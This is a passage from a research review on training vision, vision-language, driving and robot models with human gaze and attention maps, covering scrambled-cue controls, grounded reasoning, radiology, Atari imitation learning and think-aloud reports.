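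Human maps did worse than predicted ones. When Yao and colleagues added the original 20,000 photos and their human maps to the training, accuracy fell to 66.4%. They take this as evidence that the predictor had learned something general about attention. Another possibility is that maps help when they cover the same photos the network is learning from, whether people or the predictor made them.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, recorded the gaze of twenty people wearing a virtual-reality headset as they looked at all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures. The researchers enlarged the pictures with another AI model before showing them, and used the gaze path as an extra input to the classifier. Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.2% for a vision transformer and from 71.0% to 81.8% for ResNet-50.

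This result is weaker evidence about learning from people than it seems, because the classifier also received human gaze data for the test images, and a person who had looked at those images could have labeled them directly. The starting accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, where pretrained networks commonly exceed 95%.

### When inverted maps work just as well

The strongest evidence against attention maps comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a photo. Models can often do this without using the photo. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's color.

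A test called VQA-CP is meant to expose this habit. The most common answers differ between its training and test questions. For example, the usual answer to "What sport...?" might be tennis in training and volleyball in the test. A model that memorized the common answers will do badly.

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to use human attention maps to solve the problem. People had made the maps by sharpening parts of a blurred photo until they could answer a question about it. The maps covered about 6% of the questions in the full dataset.

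Selvaraju and colleagues developed HINT, a method that measures how much the score of the correct answer would change if the content of each region changed, and penalizes the model for ranking the regions differently from people. They did not use an ordinary attention loss because a model can give a region a lot of attention without using its content. When they tried such a loss, it did not reduce the model's reliance on common answers.

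Suppose the question is "Did he hit the ball?" and people rank the ball first, the bat second and the crowd third. The model's importance scores are 0.2 for the ball, 0.5 for the bat and 0.4 for the crowd. The ball scores 0.3 below the bat and 0.2 below the crowd, so the penalty is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The bat and the crowd are in the right order, so that pair adds nothing to the penalty.

HINT improved accuracy on VQA-CP by about 7 points, and a related method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), did slightly better. SCR penalizes the model when unimportant regions affect the correct answer more than important ones do. It can use attention maps, but it works better with regions identified from people's written explanations.

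Shrestha and colleagues then repeated both methods with scrambled cues. In one version they inverted the importance scores, so the model learned to rely on what people had found least relevant. In two others they used random scores, which stayed fixed in one and were redrawn on every pass through the data in the other. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on the second version of the test, VQA-CPv2.

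| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between human, inverted and random cues were not statistically significant. The models also tended to get the same questions right. HINT models trained on human and inverted cues were both right or both wrong on 90% of questions.

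Shrestha and colleagues argue that the improvement came from regularization, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The extra loss interfered with what the model had learned, including which answers were common. VQA-CPv2 reverses some of those answers, so relying on them less raises the score.

Several other results support this explanation:

- **Accuracy on the training questions fell.** It dropped from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and to 75.9% with SCR. A model that had learned to use the photo better should not have become much worse at questions it had already seen.
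- **Almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions.** "No" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so the original model got only 41.1% of these right, worse than a coin toss. HINT raised this to 65.2%, and fixed random cues raised it to 66.9%. On questions about numbers, which often require finding and counting objects, HINT improved accuracy only from 12.0% to 13.8%.
- **Accuracy fell on the ordinary test.** On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, both methods reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Remembering the common answers is useful there.

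Selvaraju and colleagues reported that HINT does not reduce ordinary accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues attribute their different result to the training data. They also saw small improvements on VQAv2 when they fine-tuned on all the training questions, but accuracy fell steadily when they used only the questions that came with maps, as in the VQA-CPv2 experiments.

To test the explanation directly, they replaced the cues with a penalty unrelated to the photo. It trains the model to give every answer a score of zero, including the correct one, alongside the normal training on correct answers. Applying the penalty to 1% of the training questions raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2, a reshuffled version of VQAv2, to 48.9%, about as much as the human cues had.

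The human cues did have some effect on how the models reached their answers. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that influenced it most was among the three that people considered most relevant. Models trained on human cues did better by this measure than those trained on scrambled ones, but only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were properly grounded.

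HINT raised the correlation between how important regions were to the model and to people only from 0.01 to 0.10. Random cues raised it to between 0.05 and 0.06, so about half of the increase didn't depend on the content of the maps. For SCR, inverted cues produced a higher correlation than human cues did.

Shrestha and colleagues showed that a model can gain eight points on a test designed to detect reliance on shortcuts even when the attention maps contribute nothing to accuracy. They tested one model on a benchmark that rewards forgetting, so attention maps may still help in other settings.

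### How well the positive results hold up

Among the positive studies, only Han and colleagues' has a full scrambled-trace control, and it found a real effect and a sizable contribution from random points. Linsley and colleagues' comparison with boxes partly substitutes for such a control, since it shows that detailed maps work better than coarse ones, but it doesn't show how much random maps would have helped. Fel and colleagues mainly compare their method with ordinary training.

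Neither of the two studies by Saab's team tested scrambled attention as a control, and neither did Yao and colleagues or Li and colleagues. The 2019 result from Saab's team looks most like regularization. Gaze helped when data was limited but not when there was more, and it usually made results more consistent between training runs. Any useful constraint on a small network might do the same. For Li and colleagues, giving the classifier the gaze path from a different image would show how much of the improvement came from the gaze rather than from the extra layers that process it.

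Other researchers have tested whether models do better when their attention resembles people's without being trained to. *VQA-MHUG* (Sood and colleagues, 2021) recorded the eye movements of 49 people as they answered questions about images, and compared them with the attention of five models. All five tended to be more accurate when their attention to the words of the question was closer to people's. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Fel and colleagues' finding that the most accurate classifiers match people less well, because the two studies looked at different tasks, and Fel and colleagues measured reliance on pixels rather than attention to words. The correlation doesn't show that training a model to copy human attention would make it more accurate, because some questions may be easy, with one obvious key word that both people and models pick out.

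## Gaze as a guide for reasoning about images

An attention map can show a classifier which parts of a photo matter, but not how to use them. Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, often write out several steps of reasoning before they answer, and those steps can stop matching the image. A model might match the wrong color to a line on a chart, for example, and then reason correctly from that mistake. Some developers therefore train models in grounded reasoning, where each step includes the coordinates of the spot it refers to. Human gaze could help with this training because it shows which spots people looked at while solving the same problem.

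Sarch and colleagues tested this idea by paying 58 participants $20 an hour to answer questions about charts, count objects and search for details in pictures. Participants rested their chins on a support while an eye tracker recorded one eye 1,000 times a second. They could zoom in on the spot they were looking at and mark objects they had already counted. This produced 2,312 trials on charts, 2,652 on counting and 2,145 on visual search. The researchers used 6,411 of the 7,109 trials for training and kept the other 698 for testing.

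The annotating model that turned the recordings into written reasoning had 122 billion parameters, and the model that learned to imitate it had 8 billion. The researchers prepared several versions of the training examples:

- Raw gaze, with no annotating model. The example lists the coordinates in order and inserts the participant's transcribed speech at the matching moments.
- Every fixation explained. The annotating model had to write a reasoning step for each place the person looked.
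- A chosen subset. It could leave fixations out, but it could not cite any other places.
- An optional hint. It could ignore any fixation and cite places where the person hadn't looked. Its instructions were to trust the image if the two disagreed.
- No gaze. It saw only the image and the question.

After this fine-tuning, most of the models were trained with reinforcement learning, without gaze data, on questions from a pool of about 117,000. Of the reward, 95% depended on getting the answer right and the rest on using the required format. The table shows average accuracy on six public benchmarks, two for each kind of task.

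| Examples used for fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 66.7% |
| Raw gaze and speech | 50.2% | 63.3% |
| Every fixation explained | 55.9% | 65.3% |
| Every fixation explained, shuffled gaze | 55.8% | not tested |
| Chosen subset of fixations | 62.8% | 67.3% |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 68.8% |
| Gaze as an optional hint | 65.3% | 68.8% |

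The annotating model accounts for most of the improvement. Its examples raised accuracy by 8.7 points without gaze data, and the gaze hint added another 1.1. That advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning. The models that had to stick to human fixations did worse than the no-gaze model both before and after reinforcement learning.

### Why full imitation hurt

People look at things for many reasons. One fixation might identify the target, another might rule out a distractor, and a third might only make up for the limits of human memory. A model trained to turn every fixation into a reasoning step learns to go back over things it has already seen.

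In the experiment, re-examination was 54.8 percentage points more common after reinforcement learning in the model trained on every fixation than in the original model. Sarch and colleagues report that this model's reasoning often became confused and fell into loops. In one example, when asked which way a person in a yellow and blue shirt was facing, it kept re-evaluating many locations, while the hint model looked at the relevant places and then answered correctly.

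After fine-tuning, explaining every fixation gave 53.1% on the counting benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for the hint. The gap was smaller on charts, at about 5 points, and on visual search, at about 8. Counting probably suffered most because people look back at objects they have already counted, and a model that writes a step for each look can easily count the same object twice.

In the shuffled version, the annotating model had to explain fixations from a different trial, and accuracy was practically the same as with fixations from the correct trial. This suggests that the format lowered accuracy. So real gaze added nothing measurable to accuracy when the model had to account for all of it. Similarly, inverted attention maps worked as well as human ones in visual question answering.

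Fine-tuning on raw gaze did even worse, leaving the model less accurate than before. Participants varied widely in how much they said, so some examples probably contained long lists of coordinates with little reasoning to connect them. The results of a separate test fit this explanation. The model reached 58.6% with only the coordinates from the hint examples, 61.9% with only the text, and 65.3% with both.

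The 2.5-point difference between the subset and the hint is harder to interpret because the annotation procedures also differed. For the subset, the annotating model described each fixation, judged its relevance, and then wrote the reasoning in a third stage, while for the hint it wrote the reasoning directly. Some of the difference may come from this simpler procedure rather than from the freedom to cite other places. The 6.9-point gap between explaining every fixation and choosing a subset doesn't have this problem, because both used three stages.

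The three approaches ranked in the same order when two other small models were fine-tuned. Gemma 3 4B scored 36.6% with every fixation explained, 41.4% with a subset and 43.6% with the hint, while MiMo-VL-7B scored 55.4%, 60.0% and 62.0%. These results support using gaze as a hint over imitating it, but they don't show that gaze helps, because neither model was also trained on examples written without gaze.

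### Measuring the match with human gaze

To compare models with people, Sarch and colleagues treated the points that a model cites in its reasoning as a prediction of where a person would look. They placed a bell-shaped hill on each point and averaged the hills into a map. They then mixed in a small uniform background, so that a fixation far from every point doesn't get a density of zero:

density at a spot = (1 − ε) × average height of the hills there + ε × uniform density

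gaze alignment = average over human fixations of log₂(density at the fixation / uniform density)

Scores are in bits per fixation. A map no better than a uniform one scores 0, and each extra bit means the map assigns twice the density to human fixations.

Suppose an image measures 1,000 units on each side, the hills have a standard deviation of 70 units, and ε is 0.4. A model cites five points that are far apart. A human fixation exactly on a cited point scores 2.1 bits, one 100 units from the nearest cited point scores 0.9 bits, and one far from every cited point scores −1.3 bits. If seven of a person's ten fixations land exactly on cited points and the other three land far from any of them, the average score is about 1.1 bits.

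The original model's alignment with human gaze was 0.46. Fine-tuning on every fixation raised this to 1.04, more than the hint (0.84) or the no-gaze examples (0.71), though the resulting model was much less accurate than with either. With shuffled gaze, alignment fell to 0.01 while accuracy stayed the same. A model's attention can therefore match human gaze more closely without its answers improving.

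For reference, when human fixations were split into two halves, each half predicted the other at 1.97 bits. The task also affects how predictable gaze is. In *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026), an existing gaze predictor scored 3.03 bits per fixation when the object people were searching for was in the picture and 1.68 when it wasn't. Those scores come from programs built to predict gaze, so they aren't directly comparable with the reasoning models' scores.

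A model can score well on measures of this kind for the wrong reasons. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* shows that always looking at the center of the image scores surprisingly well on common measures of gaze paths, at least for pictures of single objects. A habit of looking at the center probably doesn't explain the results here, because shuffled fixations preserve that habit and the model trained on them scored almost zero.

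A score based on location can also miss similarities. Two people might read the same value from a chart, one from the axis and the other from a label beside the bar, and this would count as a mismatch. *What They Saw, Not Just Where They Looked* (Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a vision-language model describe each fixated region in words, then comparing the descriptions. Sarch and colleagues' main score also leaves out the order and length of fixations, and covers only the points a model writes down, not its internal attention.

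### Equal accuracy, different methods

After reinforcement learning, the hint and no-gaze models answered the same share of questions correctly but differed on every measure of how their reasoning used the image.

| After reinforcement learning | No gaze | Gaze as an optional hint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Gaze alignment, bits per fixation | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Human fixations close to a cited point | 52.0% | 60.2% |
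| Cited points close to a human fixation | 79.8% | 83.7% |
| Points on or near the thing described | 79.8% | 84.1% |
| Claim supported by the image and point on or near target | 70.5% | 74.9% |

"Close" means within a tenth of the image's width. When the researchers counted only the first ten points, the hint model still covered 54.8% of human fixations, compared with 49.6% for the no-gaze model, so its better coverage did not come just from citing more points.

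The written reasoning also differed. Compared with the original model, the hint model broke the task into parts 18.7 percentage points more often and used landmarks to navigate the image 8.1 points more often, while the no-gaze model did each about 4 points less often. Moving on to new regions rose by 3.9 points in the hint model and 1.0 in the no-gaze model. The no-gaze model tended to reach an answer quickly and then check it. Checking rose by 25.7 points in that model and fell by 6.6 points in the hint model.

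A reviewer can look up a cited point to see whether it shows what the model claims, but only if the point is in the right place. The hint makes this somewhat more reliable, although about a quarter of the sampled claims still failed the combined test. The change in checking is less clearly an improvement, because a model that rarely checks its answers may miss errors it could have caught.

Reinforcement learning did more than gaze to make the models look where people look. It raised the no-gaze model's alignment from 0.71 to 0.99, above the hint model's score before reinforcement learning. The share of the no-gaze model's points that were on or near the target also rose, from 68.3% to 79.8%. Rewarding correct answers probably has this effect because people and models need much of the same evidence. Gaze added a smaller improvement, which remained after 400 steps of training without gaze.

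The hint model and the no-gaze model tied in overall accuracy, but their scores differed on individual benchmarks. On one visual search benchmark, the hint model scored 59.6% and the no-gaze model 57.3%. On the harder of the two counting benchmarks, the no-gaze model scored higher, with 52.9% to the hint model's 50.7%.

Models and people can also perform similarly while using different strategies. As evidence, Sarch and colleagues cite *Matched Outcomes, Divergent Gaze*, a 2026 study by Kerkouri and others of models that see only part of an image sharply at a time. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) looks for such differences by using the tokens in a model's reasoning as a stand-in for response time. In people, response time helps show how a search works. It barely rises with the number of items when the target "pops out", but rises steadily when attention moves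 from one item to the next.

*Human-Like Attention?* (2026) finds that models share many principles of human visual search but miss at least one useful strategy. One task was to find a yellow square among yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles. People found this easier than a related task because they could filter out some of the items. The models made more errors on this task than on any other whose target combined features. The models tested were not reasoning models, so models that work through an image step by step might do better.

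### How much the gaze contributed

Sarch and colleagues also tested the hint method with gaze from the wrong trials. Fine-tuning on those examples gave 63.4% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for real hints and 64.2% for no gaze. Alignment was 0.68, close to the no-gaze model's 0.71, which suggests that the annotating model mostly ignored hints that didn't fit the image. Some of the 1.9-point gap between real and wrong hints could come from the wrong hints lowering accuracy, so the 1.1-point gain over no gaze is a better estimate of what gaze added.

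Even that estimate is uncertain, because the paper's error margins for accuracy come from testing the same trained model three times. They don't measure how much the result would change if the researchers retrained the model, and a difference of about one point could easily fall within that variation. The paper also doesn't report how accurately the model trained on wrong hints placed its points, so the 4.3-point advantage in placement has no scrambled-trace control.

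Another AI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, graded the placement of points and the truth of claims, using one randomly chosen point from each of 1,500 responses per model. Two people checked 100 of its judgments without knowing which model had produced each response. They agreed with it 90% of the time on placement and 87–89% of the time on claims. Agreement was high partly because most points were acceptable. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores against GPT-6.1-Sol were 0.53 and 0.56 for placement and 0.44 and 0.31 for claims. The two people agreed with each other even less on claims, at 0.28.

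The grader's mistakes would create a false difference only if they favored one model over the other. They could, since the two models write in different styles, but nothing in the paper suggests it. The counts of exploring and checking are weaker evidence, because the model that wrote the training examples also did the counting and was given only the text of the reasoning. A sentence about checking the answer therefore counts as a check whether or not the model being tested looked at the image again.

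These results all come from one research group and one set of recordings. Sarch and colleagues also didn't test whether writing examples for several thousand more images, without gaze data, would have helped as much as recording 58 people.

### The order of a radiologist's gaze

In *Thinking with Gaze*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict where radiologists looked on chest X-rays and in what order, and this improved its diagnoses. The result seems at first to contradict the finding that models shouldn't follow human gaze too closely.

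The data came from MIMIC-EYE, a collection of X-rays with recordings of radiologists' eyes and speech as they read each image. The researchers condensed each reading into four steps, each made up of the image patches that received the most attention. The model produces four special tokens before its answer, and an added layer learns to predict each step's patches from the model's internal state at the matching token. In a second stage, the model learns to predict whether each of 14 findings is present.

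The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100 on MIMIC-EYE, and accuracy on three other collections that the researchers did not use for training.

| Training | MIMIC-EYE | CheXpert | RSNA | SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 87.6 | 55.6% | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Gaze heatmap without order | 87.5 | 58.4% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Random patches | 86.5 | 56.2% | 69.1% | 60.3% |
| Real gaze in shuffled order | 88.5 | 59.3% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
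| Real gaze in original order | 90.2 | 62.5% | 76.6% | 64.1% |
| EGMA (earlier gaze method) | 89.5 | 59.3% | 77.0% | 63.6% |

The random patches, which serve as a scrambled-trace control, gave little or no benefit. On MIMIC-EYE, training with real gaze in shuffled order scored 0.9 points higher than training on labels alone, and restoring the order added another 1.7. The order also helped on the other three collections. The paper gives no error ranges, and the advantage over EGMA is small. Li and colleagues write that their method is the most accurate on every outside collection, but in their table EGMA is slightly more accurate on RSNA. The text gives their RSNA accuracy as 77.6%, a point higher than the table does.

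The four steps summarize a gaze path, so the model doesn't have to account for every fixation. It also doesn't have to explain in words why the radiologist looked somewhere. Both features avoid the problem Sarch and colleagues had with full imitation.

Gaze order may also be more informative in radiology. Sarch and colleagues measured whether people visit regions in a consistent order, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Even two halves of the same recording scored only 0.19, partly because people return to the same regions several times. Radiologists are trained to read X-rays, so they may search them more systematically. Their recordings also include the findings they dictate as they look, which provide a natural way to divide the gaze path into steps.

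Two other chest X-ray models differ in how closely they follow gaze. GazeX, the 2-billion-parameter model in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), learns from short videos of radiologists' shifting attention, linked to particular findings or to the whole report. It also learns to put shuffled videos back in their original viewing order. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses gaze more loosely, as a probability map that guides the model's attention toward likely regions. It combines gaze with the patient's history and symptoms, which affect what a radiologist looks for.

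*MedEyes* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions about medical images. The model learns from its own attempts and from simulated search paths that imitate how clinicians scan an image and then examine suspicious areas closely. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.5 points on five benchmarks. This gain is only weak evidence about whether recording gaze is valuable, because the method changes several parts of training at once and a simulated path can't show what a particular radiologist noticed.

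## Gaze in learning to act from demonstrations

Unlike a model that answers questions about images, a program that drives a car influences which image it receives next, because each turn of the wheel changes the view. Such programs often learn by imitation, training on recordings of a person performing the task. In the simplest version, behavioral cloning, each camera frame is an example labeled with the person's action at that moment, but not with what prompted it.

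*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a failure called causal confusion, in which a learner ties an action to a cue that merely accompanied it. In its example, the camera can see a dashboard light that turns on whenever the driver brakes. A program can then match the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the program brakes, so the program has no cue to start braking. A program trained with the dashboard masked has to respond to the pedestrian in front of the car instead, and it drives well.

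Testing the program on more recordings won't reveal the problem, because the light predicts braking there too. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment in which programs that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than programs without it, but had almost twice as many collisions. Preference labels don't avoid the problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes robot experiments in which reward models picked up the wrong cues even with many preference labels.

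De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then search for the right subset. The program can try different subsets and compare the results, or ask the expert what to do where the subsets lead to different actions. Both take extra work after the demonstration, while gaze could supply some of the same information during it. If the driver watched the pedestrian and never glanced at the dashboard light, the driver's gaze distinguishes the two cues, even though the driver's actions don't.

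### What gaze can separate

In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) state the assumption behind this idea, which is that misleading cues don't affect where the expert looks. For example, switching the dashboard light on or off shouldn't change where the driver looks. They prove that if this holds, and a program's internal features contain exactly the same information as the gaze map, misleading cues can't affect the program's actions.

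But that program couldn't drive, because a gaze map shows that the driver looked at the traffic light, not whether it was red. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recognize that features limited to gaze would leave out information the program needs, so they use gaze only as a soft guide alongside the action labels.

Gaze also can't separate two cues in the same place. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies programs that see several past frames and learn to repeat the previous action. If a driver changes action in only 5% of frames, a program that always repeats the previous action is right 95% of the time but never responds to anything new. Drivers look at the road, but its movement between frames also reveals the previous action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address this form of causal confusion.

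### Masks and penalties in Atari games

Researchers have done much of the testing on Atari games, which have clear scores and to which they can add misleading cues. An early method, attention-guided imitation learning (AGIL), trains a second network to predict where a human player would look. The network that plays the game processes two copies of the screen, one complete and one multiplied by the predicted gaze map, which darkens everything far from the gaze. AGIL therefore needs the gaze predictor whenever it plays.

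Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, tested how much of AGIL's benefit came from gaze by comparing it with a control that processed two complete copies of the screen. With 300 minutes of demonstrations per game, AGIL scored on average 52% higher than behavioral cloning and the control scored 28% higher, so about half of the gain could have come from the larger network.

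Saran and colleagues' own method uses gaze only in training. It adds a coverage loss, a type of attention loss that is large where the player looked but the network's last image-processing layer responded weakly. They wanted to avoid penalizing attention to other places, because people can keep track of things without looking at them. Attention elsewhere can still raise the loss, because the network's attention weights must sum to one. If a player looks only at the ball and the network divides its attention equally between the ball and the paddle, the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69.

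With 15 minutes of demonstrations per game, the coverage loss raised scores in 19 of 20 games, by an average of 95% across all 20. Much of that average comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200. The average for the other 19 games is 42%. The only game where the score fell was *Enduro*, a racing game, from 11.7 to 4.2.

Saran and colleagues also tried maps of on-screen movement in place of gaze, using programs that learned from video alone, without a record of the player's actions. With 300 minutes of video, gaze raised scores by an average of 344% and movement by 213%. Nearly all of the difference comes from one game, *Centipede*. Across the 16 other games with a percentage for both methods, both raised scores by an average of about 108%. In many games, gaze may help mostly because eyes follow moving objects, which a program can find without an eye tracker.

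The coverage loss also helped a program that learned a reward from ranked demonstrations, raising scores in 15 of 20 games. But with 30 minutes of data, the score in *Ms. Pac-Man* fell by 40%. The player was attending to two places at once, and the network failed to capture both.

To test directly for causal confusion, Saran and colleagues displayed the player's previous action on the screen, a method they borrowed from de Haan and colleagues. Players often repeat an action for several frames, so a program can predict the next one by reading the display, without learning to play. Training with gaze reduced the confusion but left most of it in place. The display lowered behavioral cloning's scores by an average of 48%, compared with 34% for programs trained with gaze. In *H.E.R.O.*, the losses were 99% and 47%.

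### Shaping the features directly

GABRIL, a method from Banayeeanzade and colleagues, makes a gaze map by turning each gaze point into a blurred spot and adding fainter spots for gaze shortly before and after. It makes a second map by averaging the strength of the network's responses at each location in its last image-processing layer, then penalizes the squared difference between the two maps. This penalty discourages strong responses where the player didn't look, and does so more directly than the coverage loss. GABRIL doesn't need gaze data after training.

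Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games and trained eight programs for each game and method. The table gives the average change in score compared with behavioral cloning.

| Method | How it uses gaze | Ordinary games | Previous action displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Extra input | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| AGIL | Masks a second copy of the screen | +3.5% | +8.0% |
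| Coverage loss | Penalizes missing what the player looked at | +1.4% | +0.8% |
| GRIL | Predicts gaze as a second output | +5.2% | +12.8% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | Switches off features far from the gaze more often | +9.6% | +17.9% |
| GABRIL | Matches features to the gaze map | +13.0% | +27.1% |
| OREO | None; randomly hides whole objects | +13.0% | +11.3% |

OREO, which uses no gaze data, matched GABRIL on ordinary games. GABRIL did better when the screen contained a misleading cue, which is where gaze should help most. Combining GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout improved results further, with gains of 22.7% and 32.7%.

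Even so, gaze removed only part of the damage. Based on the per-game scores, displaying the previous action lowered behavioral cloning's score by an average of 30% and GABRIL's by 22%. The experiment also had no scrambled-trace control. In de Haan and colleagues' version, the display sits in a corner of the screen, where players have little reason to look. A map that simply favored the center might be just as effective as gaze at discouraging a network from reading the display.

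The coverage loss did far worse here than in Saran and colleagues' experiment, possibly because Saran's recordings came from a version of the games that paused at every frame until the player acted. This gave players time to look at everything important, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues' players had no such pauses. Baseline behavioral cloning also scored 319 in *Enduro* here, compared with about 12 in the earlier experiment, so gaze had less room to improve the score.

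Banayeeanzade and colleagues then tested GABRIL on simulated driving, using 71 minutes of demonstrations across ten tasks chosen as likely to cause confusion. It improved on behavioral cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on new routes with different weather and lighting. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other errors. GABRIL also did better than the other gaze methods tested, but the researchers trained only one program per method, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

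Recording gaze for every demonstration may not be necessary. In two Atari games, GABRIL still performed reasonably well with gaze for only 20% of the data.

### From first-person video to robots

Pani and Yang used an attention loss to train first-person video models that predict what the camera wearer will do next. The models don't act, but a robot assistant would need to know this. Gaze improved the predictions of all five models tested, by 0.09 to 0.10 on the study's similarity score. On a second collection of videos, without further training, it improved them by 0.05 to 0.09.

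The gains depended on how Pani and Yang prepared the gaze data. With a single gaze point per frame, four of the five models made slightly worse predictions than with no gaze data. A single point may be recorded while the eye is jumping, and it narrows the model's attention to a very small area. The gains appeared when Pani and Yang combined gaze over 200 milliseconds, shifted earlier points to follow movement in the scene, and dropped frames in which too much of the view had changed.

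Gaze may also have made the descriptions more faithful to the video. Human evaluators found objects or actions that weren't in the video in 41 of 200 descriptions from the ordinary model and 28 of 200 from the gaze-trained one, but a difference this size could be chance. Pani and Yang ran controls for the added layers and the format of the gaze data, but didn't test gaze from the wrong video.

In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) extended the approach to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Robot training data rarely includes eye tracking, so they used synthetic gaze. A predictor trained on first-person video of people estimated where a person would look in the robot's footage.

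On four sets of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. With a different robot model, it rose from 68.5% to 74.2%. A physical robot placed a cube on a plate in 44% of attempts instead of 32%, and moved several cups into a container in 40% instead of 30%.

On the set that tests spatial instructions, such as picking up the bowl next to the plate, Pani and Yang compared several sources of gaze:

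| Gaze used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9% |
| Equal weight everywhere | 57.1% |
| Predictor for single images (DeepGaze) | 86.3% |
| Predictor for first-person video | 95.5% |
| Same predictor, adjusted using recorded gaze | 94.8% |

For the last row, an eye tracker recorded people's gaze as they watched the simulated robot. Their gaze added nothing beyond what the original predictor supplied.

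The robot performed much worse with equal weights than with no gaze, so the comparison with DeepGaze is more informative. DeepGaze realistically estimates where people look, but it processes one frame at a time and can't track the action. Its maps barely helped, which suggests that the benefit depends on gaze that fits the task. A stricter control would use gaze from a different moment or task, but Pani and Yang don't report one.

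The gaze-trained robot still outperformed the ordinary one when conditions changed, but it wasn't consistently less sensitive to the changes. Different lighting lowered its score on the spatial tasks by 6.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the ordinary robot. Camera noise lowered it by 4.2 points, compared with 3.8, and losing one camera lowered it by 31.2, compared with 29.6.

### Where gaze misleads

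The robot also did worse on some tasks, although its average improved. Half of the gain on the ten spatial tasks came from picking up a bowl next to a plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%. Success fell from 100% to 91.3% when the bowl was on a cookie box, and from 80% to 73.3% when it was in a cabinet drawer. Adjusting the predictor with recorded gaze didn't bring either task back to its original level. In one failed attempt, the model attended to the cabinet handle instead of the bowl.

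People also use things they aren't looking at. Saran and colleagues found that a skilled *Breakout* program, trained by trial and error, relied on more of the screen than people looked at. Pani and Yang gave their robot images that were sharp at the predicted gaze point and blurred elsewhere. Its success rate fell to 78.5%, below the 85.9% of the robot trained without gaze, probably because the robot needed to see the table and surrounding objects. A person can remember what is at the edge of the scene, or see enough of it without looking directly at it.

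Timing causes another mismatch. When people handle objects, their eyes often move to the next target before their hands do, so a gaze point may explain a later action. GABRIL and the robot method both blend gaze from nearby frames to allow for this. Blending helps with short delays, but it can't connect an action to something the person saw much earlier.

Some glances have nothing to do with the task. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded recordings in which the player or driver was distracted, which is easier in a laboratory than in ordinary driving. If a driver looks at the brake light on the dashboard, gaze training will reinforce the cue it was meant to remove. A program trained on one driver's gaze may also copy that driver's personal habits, such as how often they check a mirror.

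The device used to give a demonstration can change where people look. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compared gaze recorded with different devices. Natural gaze gave the best results, including under unfamiliar conditions. The worst results came from gaze recorded with a leader-follower device, in which the person moves one robot arm by hand and a second arm copies it. Some gaze-trained robots did worse than those trained without gaze. One explanation is that operators watch the robot's gripper to control it, although the robot's sensors already provide the gripper's position. Gaze on the object or its destination gives the robot more information about the goal.

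Gaze can also show a robot what someone wants at that moment. *Gaze2Act* (2026) uses a person's gaze during operation as well as in training, so the person can keep guiding the robot while it works. *Eye, Robot* (2025) uses no human gaze. Its robot learns where to point its movable camera through reinforcement learning, so it learns to look at what helps it do the task with its own camera and arm.

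## Spoken and written reasoning as training data

Gaze shows where a driver looked, but not why. A driver who glances at a parked van may be reading the sign on its side or watching for a child to step out from behind it. A recording of the driver thinking aloud could reveal the reason, but only if people describe their thinking accurately, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether they do.

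### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people who think aloud put into words what is in their short-term memory, the small amount of information they are attending to at that moment. They distinguish three cases:

1. The information is already in words, as when someone does arithmetic by muttering the numbers. The person only has to say it.
2. The information is in another form, such as a mental image, and the person has to translate it. This takes time but shouldn't change how they think.
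3. The question asks for something they wouldn't normally attend to, such as their motives. They have to infer an answer, which can change how they do the task and may be wrong.

Ericsson and Simon accept that verbal reports are incomplete, because practiced skills become automatic and leave little in short-term memory. But they argue that what people do say while working is usually accurate. In one card-sorting experiment they cite, people said where they would put each card, and they put it somewhere else on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

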